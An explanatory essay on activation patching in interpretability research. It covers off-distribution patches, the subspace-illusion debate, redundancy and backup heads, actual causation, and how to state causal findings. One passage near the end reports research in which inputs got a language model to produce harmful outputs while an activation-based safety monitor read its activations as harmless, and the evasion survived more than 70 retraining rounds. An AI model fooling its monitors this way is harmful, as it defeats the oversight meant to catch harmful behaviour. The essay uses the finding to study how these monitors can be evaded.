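Grant and colleagues suggest checking the result by moving each altered state to the nearest blend of natural A states. Both states then become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the score falls to 0, and the network no longer classifies them as A. The researchers take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural states. However, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) isn't a natural state either, but the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify even that average as A. The check is therefore weaker evidence than the table, which shows directly that k3 never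 comes on otherwise.

A patch that works as intended in one context can also have an unintended effect in another. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a class C and a number representing the context. When the number is 0, the first altered B state gives the answer A, as intended. When it is 0.8, the same state gives C, although no natural state gives C in that context. An experimenter who tested only the first context would miss this, and nobody can test every context of a large model.

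Hidden pathways in real models are hard to study because researchers rarely know where they are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by adding known pathways to real models. The added pathways have no effect on the benchmark's prompts, so the ordinary computation stays the same. Researchers can then score a method for detecting harmful departures against cases where they know the answer.

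### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers were already arguing about hidden pathways in 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described what they called an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x by way of three activations:

g1 = x, g2 = 0, g3 = x

y = 2 × g2 + g3

Nothing uses g1. The output would respond to g2, but g2 is always 0. Only g3 carries x to the output. Patching g1 alone or g2 alone from one input into another therefore doesn't change the output.

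Suppose the base input is x = 1, the source input is x = 5, and we patch along the direction in which g1 and g2 rise together. The source has more of this direction only because its g1 is higher, but the patch raises both activations by 2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. Although g1 varies with x, it has no effect on the output. The output changes only because the patch raises g2, which is constant in ordinary runs. Patching them together makes the direction look like the place where the network stores x.

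This patch is misleading because the later steps respond to the new value of g2, not because it creates a state that no input produces. Patching g3, as everyone would recommend, also creates such a state, (1, 0, 5), but the mismatch between g1 and g3 doesn't affect the later steps.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They swapped the order of the two names between the base and source prompts, and trained a direction to carry this information in an MLP between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Its 3,072 activations feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in it have no effect on anything later.

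For comparison, they trained a second direction just after the same layer, in the main list of numbers that the layers read from and add to. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model tends to give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the main list |
|---|---|---|
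| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later steps ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the main list, "later steps" means just three Name Mover Heads, because other heads between them use every direction. This is why patching the ignored part still has some effect.)

Without the ignored part, the direction in the main list keeps most of its effect, while the one in the MLP loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch in this MLP is therefore poor evidence of what the MLP learned.

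Methods for editing facts change a model's weights so that, for instance, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening along one direction in the model's activations. The interventions had almost no effect once the researchers removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output by itself. An edit can apparently succeed by creating a new pathway to the answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the old fact.

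Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to g3 in the three-activation network. The output depends only on 2 × g2 + g3, so most of the g3 direction counts as ignored. When they remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the obviously correct direction seems to fail the test.

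This result depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short, while Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1. With that scaling the output is 5 again, so the test accepts g3, although Wu and colleagues expect scaling to make the test do worse. But the test also accepts the suspicious direction, because the output uses only one combination and whatever remains of any direction has to point along it. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, though it has more dimensions to use in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768.

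More importantly, Wu and colleagues object that the suspicious direction may be a real part of how the network works. The copying network can be redescribed as computing x − x + x, where g1 and g2 together carry a positive and a negative copy of x to the output, and g3 carries another copy. The patch changes the positive copy in g1 and g2 but not the negative one. The two routes from b to y in the small network cancel in the same way.

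Makelov and colleagues accept that such a redescription is possible, and that it is hard to say what would make a mechanistic explanation the true one. But they doubt that the redescription fits GPT-2. They argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain a suspicious direction. It would be surprising if all these MLPs contained contributions that happened to cancel almost exactly, and the result with random weights suggests that such directions exist whatever the MLP does.

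The two sides also disagree about how strong the experimental evidence is. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, a direction in the main list reached 70%. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference without changing any answers, for example if the difference was already tiny. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably shifts the logit difference by nearly half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

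Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, so it matches an algorithm that always returns that answer. It probably wouldn't work for other facts.

I think Makelov and colleagues are right that patching their direction doesn't show that the order of the names reaches GPT-2's answer through this MLP on ordinary sentences. The direction does give an experimenter some control over the answer, and Wu and colleagues can fairly call that a discovery about the network. But patching the whole MLP gives better evidence about ordinary sentences, and it suggests that the MLP's overall contribution is small and has the opposite sign.

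### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the direction in the MLP has a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. The same thing happens in the small network. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, patching h1 raises y by 1, patching h2 lowers it by 1, and patching both leaves it unchanged.

Tanyel and Ayvaz proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In a nonlinear network, this holds only approximately, for small changes. Patching one part therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

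Training can favour such parts. The usual objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding a direction for making the source's answer more probable, even after patching that direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, the model Qwen2.5-0.5B classified movie reviews, and patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of this excess across fourteen models.

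This also affects the direction that Makelov and colleagues trust, since it scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole main list. Even when a direction carries the right information, some of its measured effect may come from how researchers trained it.

### Which variable did the patch change?

Woodward requires an intervention on X to affect Y only through X. In the copying network, the patch meets this condition if X is the amount of the suspicious direction in the state, because the patch changes that amount and nothing perpendicular to it. The amount is therefore a cause of y by Woodward's definition, which doesn't require its new value to occur alongside the usual values of everything else.

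If X is the network's own record of x, the patch fails the condition, because the record the network uses is in g3, which the patch leaves at 1, and the effect reaches the output through g2. Grant and colleagues' example has the same problem if the experimenter claims to have changed the signal the network normally uses to recognise an A. When k3 produces the score, the effect bypasses that signal.

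Woodward's theory allows off-distribution states but requires experimenters to say which variable they changed. *Position* says the assumptions behind activation patching include "pathway exclusivity", which means that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. Without this assumption, an experimenter who finds that an activation affects the output can't conclude that the network uses the activation in the way they described. The size of the effect can't justify the assumption, since a dormant circuit can produce an effect of any size once the patch activates it.

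### Inserting real values, staying close, or changing the input

Experimenters can avoid inserting values that an activation never has by taking the value from a real run. Some experiments instead multiply a feature by as much as 15, which Grant and colleagues mention as a likely source of unnatural states. But values from real runs can still form unnatural combinations, such as the state (2, 1).

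Patching can't create an unnatural state if the experimenter replaces everything the output depends on, for instance one layer's activations at every position in the text. The patched run then continues exactly as the source run did. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, this has the same effect as replacing the input. But such a patch can't show where in a network something happens, because every layer gives the same result. To find that out, an experimenter has to mix two runs.

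Another remedy is to keep the patched state close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. If ĥ is the patched state and h* is this average, the penalty is

½ × ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ × cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term grows with the distance between the two states, and the second decreases as their directions become more similar. A weight ε sets how much the penalty counts relative to producing the intended output.

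With small values of ε, the penalty reduced the distance from natural states in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested a modified penalty, applied only along the learned directions, on an artificial task with ten classes. Training with this penalty instead of the usual objective reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on a group of classes they hadn't been trained on.

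The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still open a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural states with the right combination of values. For the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate extra text to get such states. In the small network, no input gives both h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so there is nothing to average for that combination. An average of natural states may also be unnatural, like (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) above.

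Researchers can also keep the patch as it is and measure how unusual the patched states are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for the language model Gemma 3. After each of three kinds of intervention, the states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the unaltered ones, and their lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. The paper compares these figures with the natural variation across 3,000 trials, where 90% of the similarities were between 0.997 and 1 and 90% of the length ratios were between 0.90 and 1.11. Interventions at a neighbouring position moved the states about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence.

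This is good evidence that the effect didn't come from general disruption, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, since a small change in one direction may be enough to activate it. Grant and colleagues suggest also checking which ReLUs are active in the patched run but never in natural runs. In their example, this check would have exposed k3.

Bleher changes the input instead of overwriting activations, which avoids unnatural combinations of them. He describes this as a counterfactual about a particular run rather than an intervention. The usual counterfactual in a structural causal model cuts a variable off from its causes, whereas Bleher changes the causes until the variable has the value he wants.

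The table compares these approaches for the base input (1, 0), when the experimenter wants to know about h1 = 2.

| What the experimenter does | Hidden state | y | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites h1 alone | (2, 1) | 3 | What would y be if h1 were 2 and h2 stayed at 1? |
| Overwrites h1, then moves to the nearest blend of ordinary states | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | What is y in a less unusual state close to the patched one? |
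| Changes the input to (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | What would y be if the input had made h1 equal to 2? |

Only overwriting h1 by itself isolates its contribution to y. Moving to the nearest blend also changes h2 and partly undoes the change to h1. Changing the input shows what happens on an ordinary run, but it can't separate the input's effect through h1 from its effect through h2.

Changing the input also requires choosing a new one. If a and b can be any numbers, many inputs make h1 equal to 2. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, raising b to 1 leaves y at 2, while raising a to 2 makes it 4. Bleher's results are somewhat sensitive to the choice of inputs for a related reason. Using only attainable states also doesn't guarantee that the links he finds reflect something the network learned. Networks with random weights gave structures about as large as trained ones, and in five of twelve comparisons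 the random network's structure was larger.

A language model's input is a sentence, which nobody can change gradually. An experimenter can swap two names and see whether GPT-2 Small still picks the right one, and every state in that test comes from a real sentence. But the test can't show whether the S-Inhibition Heads carried the information. To find that out, the experimenter has to patch those heads, which mixes two runs, and then needs an independent reason to think the later heads respond to the mixture as they would to an ordinary sentence.

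## What does patching show when several parts can do the same work?

Suppose that the last step of a network takes the larger of two activations:

y = max(h1, h2)

Suppose an output y is 1 if either of two activations, h1 and h2, is 1, and 0 otherwise. On an input where both are 1, overwriting either one with 0 leaves y at 1, because the other is still 1. An experimenter who patches one activation at a time will conclude that neither matters, although overwriting both with 0 changes y to 0. The output is overdetermined, since each activation is enough to produce it.

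A second network has a main part, m, and a backup, k:

m = x

k = ReLU(x − m)

y = m + k

When x is 1, m and y are 1 and k is 0. Overwriting m with 0 raises k to 1, so y doesn't change. Overwriting k with 0 changes nothing, because k is already 0. Philosophers call this preemption, because m produces the output that k would otherwise have produced.

The simplest counterfactual theories define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. By that test, h1, h2 and m cause nothing on these runs. This seems plainly wrong for m, since it supplied the whole sum and k supplied nothing. Someone who thinks of causes as producing their effects can say that m produced the output, even though the output doesn't depend on m.

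Woodward's definition of a direct cause does better than the but-for test because it lets us hold other variables fixed. If we hold h2 at 0, changing h1 changes y, so h1 is a direct cause of y. But k is also a direct cause of y in the second network, since the last step adds it in. We can therefore use the definition to identify which variables *can* affect y, but not which ones made y equal 1 on this run.

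### Causes on a particular run

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causes on a particular occasion, or actual causes, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In his version, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X has the values x on the run, and the outcome occurs.
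2. The outcome would not occur if we gave X some other values while holding a suitable set W of other variables at the values they had on the run. (W may be empty.)
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Let the outcome be that y is positive. In the backup network, we hold k at 0, its value on the run, and overwrite m with 0. Then y is 0, so m's being 1 is an actual cause of the outcome. k's being 0 isn't an actual cause, because raising k would leave y positive. Halpern gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused the breakage and Billy's didn't.

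An experimenter can hold k fixed by overwriting it with its value from the unaltered run. Path patching, a variant of activation patching that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, has the same effect here because the change in m reaches only the last step, and k still receives the original m.

Suppose y = max(h1, h2) and both activations are 1 on the run. Neither activation passes Halpern's test alone, because y stays at 1 while the other is held at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers y to 0, so the pair is the cause and each activation is part of it. The two earlier versions of the definition counted h1 and h2 as separate causes, because they allowed us to test one activation with the other set to 0, a value it didn't have on the run.

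Halpern made his definition stricter because considering other circumstances can lead us to count too many things as causes. In one of his examples, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. Similarly, experimenters who switch one component off and another on may find an activation that matters only in the situation they have created.

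The verdict on h1 and h2 also depends on how the network computes the maximum. One way to do it with a ReLU is

g = ReLU(h2 − h1)

y = h1 + g

When h1 and h2 are both 1, g is 0. If we hold g at 0 and overwrite h1 with 0, y falls to 0. This makes h1 an actual cause by itself, while h2 isn't part of any actual cause. If the programmer had swapped h1 and h2 in these formulas, h2 would be the cause. The first small case is now a version of the second. Halpern describes a forest fire with the same structure, where either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough, and he thinks the verdict *should* change when we add variables for how the fire came about. We choose how much of this detail to include when we model a forest fire, but a network's computation graph already contains it.

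Finding actual causes can take a lot of computation, because we may have to try many sets X and, for each of them, many sets W. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) does this for the inputs to neural networks, such as the facts about a loan applicant that lead a network to predict a high risk of default. Its algorithm avoids checking every combination separately, and could find every minimal cause within three minutes per case in models with up to 28 variables and as many as 2.3 × 10^13 combinations. By comparison, GPT-2 Small's attention heads alone form about 2 × 10^43 different sets. In the paper, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause.

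### Why the two directions of patching disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why patching clean values into a corrupted run can give a different result from patching corrupted values into a clean one. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean run and both 0 on the corrupted run, and the experimenter patches only A.

| | A's clean value in the corrupted run | A's corrupted value in the clean run |
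|---|---|---|
| AND: C = min(A, B) | C stays at 0 | C falls to 0 |
| OR: C = max(A, B) | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1 |

The first column tests whether A's clean value is sufficient to restore the output when B is corrupted, and the second tests whether A's clean value is necessary when B is clean. It is necessary but not sufficient with an AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary with an OR gate.

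Patching a late component can also hide the contributions of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. The behaviour breaks if the head, the neuron or either word's initial activations are replaced with values from a run on random words. In the random-word run, the neuron is the only one of these whose clean value restores the behaviour by itself, because that value already reflects both words. This shows that the neuron's value is enough to produce the answer, but not how the neuron got that value.

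Patching in both directions, by corrupting activations on the clean run and restoring them on the corrupted run, finds every part of a two-input AND or OR gate, but it can miss parts of other circuits. Suppose y is 1 if at least two of three activations are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all three are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, corrupting or restoring any one of them doesn't change y, so the experimenter has to patch pairs.

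The backup network is harder still to analyze. Inserting m's clean value into the corrupted run, where x is 0, raises y to 1, so patching in this direction identifies m. But patching in either direction can't identify k, which is 0 on both runs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Setting k to 1 on the corrupted run shows that k can raise the output. However, no ordinary input makes k equal to 1, so this result doesn't show that k contributes to any ordinary answer.

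### Backup heads and self-repair

Head 10.6 is one of the backups that Wang and colleagues found for GPT-2 Small's Name Mover Heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a measure of how strongly the head directly favours the right name over the wrong one rises from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 when the main heads are removed. The same measure stays near zero for a randomly chosen comparison head.

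Head 10.6 already attends to the right name in the intact model, as a Name Mover Head does. In general, attention to the names separates the known backups from other heads very well, so researchers can look for likely backups without removing anything. They still need an intervention to find out whether those heads compensate.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed a whole attention layer from a language model during factual recall, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the most probable token. These effects are surprising because they occurred even in models trained without dropout, which would have trained parts of the network to compensate for each other.

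Heimersheim and Nanda report that other components made up for about 70% of the ablated component's effect. If a component adds X to a score and others restore 0.7X when it is ablated, the measured effect is only 0.3X. That is often still large enough to notice, so they think the main component is usually visible. But ranking components by their ablation effects could put one with good backups below one that contributes much less and has no backups.

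The word "backup" suggests that a component does nothing until another one fails. The following small network gives the same 70% without anything that fits this description:

c = −0.7 × m

y = m + c

When m is 1, c is −0.7 and y is 0.3. Removing m takes away 1, but c rises from −0.7 to 0, so y falls by only 0.3. The two routes from m to y partly cancel, and 0.3 correctly measures how much y depends on m. An experimenter might say that c had made up for most of the loss, but c opposes m whenever m is active and never does m's work, so this is not a case of overdetermination or preemption.

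Researchers have found components like c. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work on a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If removing an earlier head weakens the prediction, this head has less to suppress. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found late neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it does have a single explanation, that the opposition is already present before anything is removed.

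Their experiment varies a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core neurons to values on a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each point, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right verdict, and they fitted a straight line:

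E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here own_r is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is the slope. A component that switches on only when the core's signal gets too weak should give a flat line followed by a rise.

Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, which they call counterweights, the slope was negative, so the component contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½, typically to within 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect object task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

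This is good evidence that many components respond smoothly to the loss of a signal, but weaker evidence that they don't act as backups, since in the network with m and k, k also rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as m falls from 1 to 0. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, so a head could qualify even if it favours the right answer on ordinary runs, as head 10.6 does. Their clearest cases are neurons that oppose the right verdict in the unaltered model. One in Google's Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. They selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

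Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more and more, while other heads almost stopped suppressing copied tokens. When the experimenters removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads must therefore respond to something besides the loss of that direct input, which counts against a single explanation of self-repair.

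### Counting the explanations of a small network

If several parts can do the same work, several circuits may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 gave only correct answers.

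For each of the 85 circuits, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These alignments used ordinary groups of neurons, without the powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues needed for their theorem.

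The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

| | Two neurons per hidden layer (median) | Five neurons per hidden layer (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Alignments with an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had just one circuit with just one reading, and fewer than 2% had just one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alternatives, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

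Some of these explanations may conflict less than the totals make it seem. In a network where h1 and h2 both equal x and y is their maximum, the circuits h1 alone, h2 alone, and both together all pass the test. A single account explains all three results, namely that the network computes x twice and takes the larger copy. Deleting the rest of a network tests whether a circuit is sufficient by itself, but it can't show which parts were at work before the deletion.

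The hundreds of readings per circuit are a separate problem, because the neurons are the same in each and only the description changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting what counts as an acceptable explanation when the data fit too many descriptions, and testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions, when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour.

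Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple explanations will be enough, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different account for using one more neuron. They suggest that an explanation should also have to show that the parts it leaves out have no relevant effect. In the network with two copies of x, this would rule out the claim that h1 is the whole circuit, because h2 can maintain the output when h1 is gone.

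### Missing causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that these problems bias interpretability research in predictable ways. Redundancy seems to be common in trained networks, since engineers can often remove many of a model's weights without much loss of performance. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another to political terms, and both raise the activation of a third that predicts names of countries. If either is enough to bring the third close to its maximum, removing one will barely change the third's activation on texts that contain both kinds of term. On a text about rivers, only the first would be active, so the effect of removing it would be easy to see. Mueller therefore recommends using varied data and intervening on several components together.

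He also says that in cases of preemption, a simple ablation will find the main component and miss the backup. That fits the partial compensation seen in language models, but not the network with m and k, where the backup fully compensates and removing m has no effect.

Effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a redundant component might show a small effect rather than none. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they still sort components into those that matter and those that don't. But he concedes that, as of his paper, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination, as in y = max(h1, h2), in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects often add up, and each is then detectable. Backups, by contrast, were already well documented.

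Mueller also argues that we can't join causal links into a chain without further evidence, because dependence isn't transitive. In the small network from earlier sections, for example, y depends on h1 and h1 depends on b, but y doesn't depend on b.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee dependence carries over from the first variable to the last. Each value of the middle variable must result from some value of the first, and every path from the first to the last must go through the middle one. The small network fails the second condition, because b also reaches y through h2. A large network has so many parallel paths that Mueller expects dependence to carry over only if all the information must pass through a bottleneck. A layer's complete output can be a bottleneck, but a single neuron or head rarely is.

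If researchers keep only the components that change the final output, their circuit may therefore leave out the steps that explain how those components got their values. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller repeated the search, looking for what changed the feature's activation instead of what changed the model's answer. He found features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences.

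The second search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations. These features may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Including every local cause would make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller suggests prioritising those that most help describe the behaviour briefly, and testing the result on different data.

### Can one part be the home of a function?

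Redundancy is partly a technical problem. A single patch misses h1 and h2, but an experimenter who tries all four combinations of keeping and removing them will learn that either one is enough. The same method works for larger groups, and researchers have complete access to the network, but the number of combinations grows too quickly. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers could test all of those, but nobody could test every possible set of heads.

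Researchers can instead search step by step, removing the most important head, then the most important of those that remain, and so on. This can find a backup once the main head is gone. But with y = max(h1, h2), no single removal has any effect, so the search has no basis for choosing what to remove first.

A more radical view is that redundancy reflects what functions are, and that better experiments won't remove it. Philosophers of mind have long argued that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that very different physical states can play the same role. If creatures with very different brains can all feel pain, pain can't be one particular kind of brain state. Similarly, if several heads can supply the right name, supplying the name can't be identical to the activity of any one head. Someone who asks where in the network this function is located may wrongly assume that it has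 a single location.

Experiments on safety monitors support this view. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that detect harmful outputs by reading a language model's activations. They found inputs that led the model to produce such outputs while the monitor classified its activations as harmless. They then retrained the monitor on those activations and attacked again, and the attack kept succeeding for more than 70 rounds. The model could evidently produce the same kind of behaviour from many different internal states.

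These results are still consistent with the behaviour having causes inside the network. Each harmful output came from a particular run, in which the activations had definite values that an experimenter could have patched. Multiple realisability allows an answer to depend on a particular head, just as it allows a particular pain to depend on a particular brain state. But if a head supplied the name on one run, we can't infer that it is what supplies names in general.

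We can often locate the function by choosing a coarser variable, which attributes the function to the pair of activations together. Let H be 1 if at least one of h1 and h2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. Then y depends on H, even when both activations are 1 and y doesn't depend on either alone. List and Menzies's proportionality requirement favours H as the cause, and a constructive abstraction can assign both activations to one variable of the algorithm.

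The coarser variable works perfectly here because it doesn't matter which activation is 1. But if a backup restores only 70% of the main part's contribution, "at least one of them is active" covers states with different effects, much as total cholesterol does. Grouping also becomes less informative as more parts can take over. If almost any part of a network could do the job after some adjustment, we would learn very little by naming the group.

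Which parts the group should include depends on what someone wants to know or do. An engineer who wants to stop the second small network from producing its output has to disable both m and k. But k was 0 when the unaltered network produced a 1, so an explanation of that run should name m but not k.

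## How should an interventional finding be stated?

An experimenter who overwrites some activations and sees the output change can state the result more or less strongly. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, using the S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues patched in GPT-2 Small as the example.

| Claim | In the example | What it assumes in addition |
|---|---|---|
| This patch changed this output | With these two sentences, overwriting the heads' outputs made the model favour "John" over "Mary" | The program overwrote what the experimenter meant it to, and the unpatched run shows what would otherwise have happened |
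| This component makes a difference on ordinary runs | On sentences of this kind, the model's choice of name depends on what these heads carry | The tested sentences are typical, and later layers respond to the patched states as they do to ordinary ones |
| This is the mechanism | The heads pass on which name occurs twice, and the Name Mover Heads use this to copy the other one | The account leaves out no important part, and it describes correctly what each part carries |
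| The network implements this algorithm | GPT-2 Small finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other | An acceptable alignment map matches the algorithm's variables to activations, and the match holds for interventions nobody has tried |

The claim about a single patch needs very few assumptions. Its truth follows arithmetically from the weights and the two sentences, so anyone with a copy of the model can check it.

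A claim about ordinary runs should be tested on typical sentences, and a larger random sample helps with that. It doesn't help show that later layers process patched states as they do ordinary ones, because a patch could create off-distribution states that activate a dormant pathway on every sentence in the sample.

Wang and colleagues also had evidence for a mechanism. Their ablations suggested that the circuit was missing little, and they varied the source sentences to test what information the S-Inhibition Heads carry.

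Unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm for a task, so anyone who says that a network implements an algorithm has to specify which maps they allowed. To say that it implements that algorithm rather than a rival, they must also have tested the rival.

The stronger of these claims don't always imply the weaker ones. Redundancy can hide part of a mechanism, so a patch with no effect is weak evidence against the mechanism until the experimenter has looked for backup components.

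### Rewriting a claim of causal proof

In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Max van Duijn and colleagues call patching indispensable "for moving from speculative interpretation to rigorous causal proof". An experiment can prove a claim about a single patch. But the studies they cite make claims about where models store facts and how attention heads work together, and patching a sample of prompts can't prove those.

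One of these is a 2022 study of factual recall by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They gave a model a prompt that called for a fact, such as the city where a building stands, and added enough random noise to the initial activations for the building's name that the model no longer gave the answer. Then they restored activations from a run without noise, a few at a time. Restoring middle-layer MLP activations at the end of the name often brought the answer back. But no prompt produces the noisy activations, so the restored runs mixed ordinary values with values the later layers never otherwise receive.

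At the strength this evidence allows, the sentence might read:

Activation patching measures how much a network's output changes when chosen activations are replaced with their values from another run. A large change is evidence that the network's answers depend on those activations, provided that the tested prompts are typical and later layers process the patched states as they would ordinary ones.

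A sentence about only the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied could also say what the S-Inhibition Heads carry, because Wang and colleagues tested that separately. The textbook also presents causal scrubbing as a step towards a science in which "one can prove that a model uses a specific algorithm". But scrubbing can miss an activation that the algorithm includes and the network ignores, so passing the test is evidence for the algorithm but not proof.

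### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues also edited facts by changing weights in the middle-layer MLPs that their restoring experiments had identified. The edits worked, and it was natural to conclude that they worked because the model stored the facts in those MLPs.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this idea, mainly on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured how well restoring activations at each layer brought the answer back. They then edited the fact at various layers and measured how well each edit succeeded. The two measurements were almost unrelated, and edits often worked well in layers where restoring had little effect. They also designed editing tasks that were more like the restoring experiment. In one of these, the restoring results helped predict how well an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer predicted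 it far better.

Meng and colleagues' restoring results were still true, but they answered a different question. Consider a network with three steps:

p = x, q = p, y = q

Patching p changes y, so y depends on p. But replacing the last line with y = 5 also sets the output, without changing p. An edit can therefore control the answer from a place that never stored the original fact.

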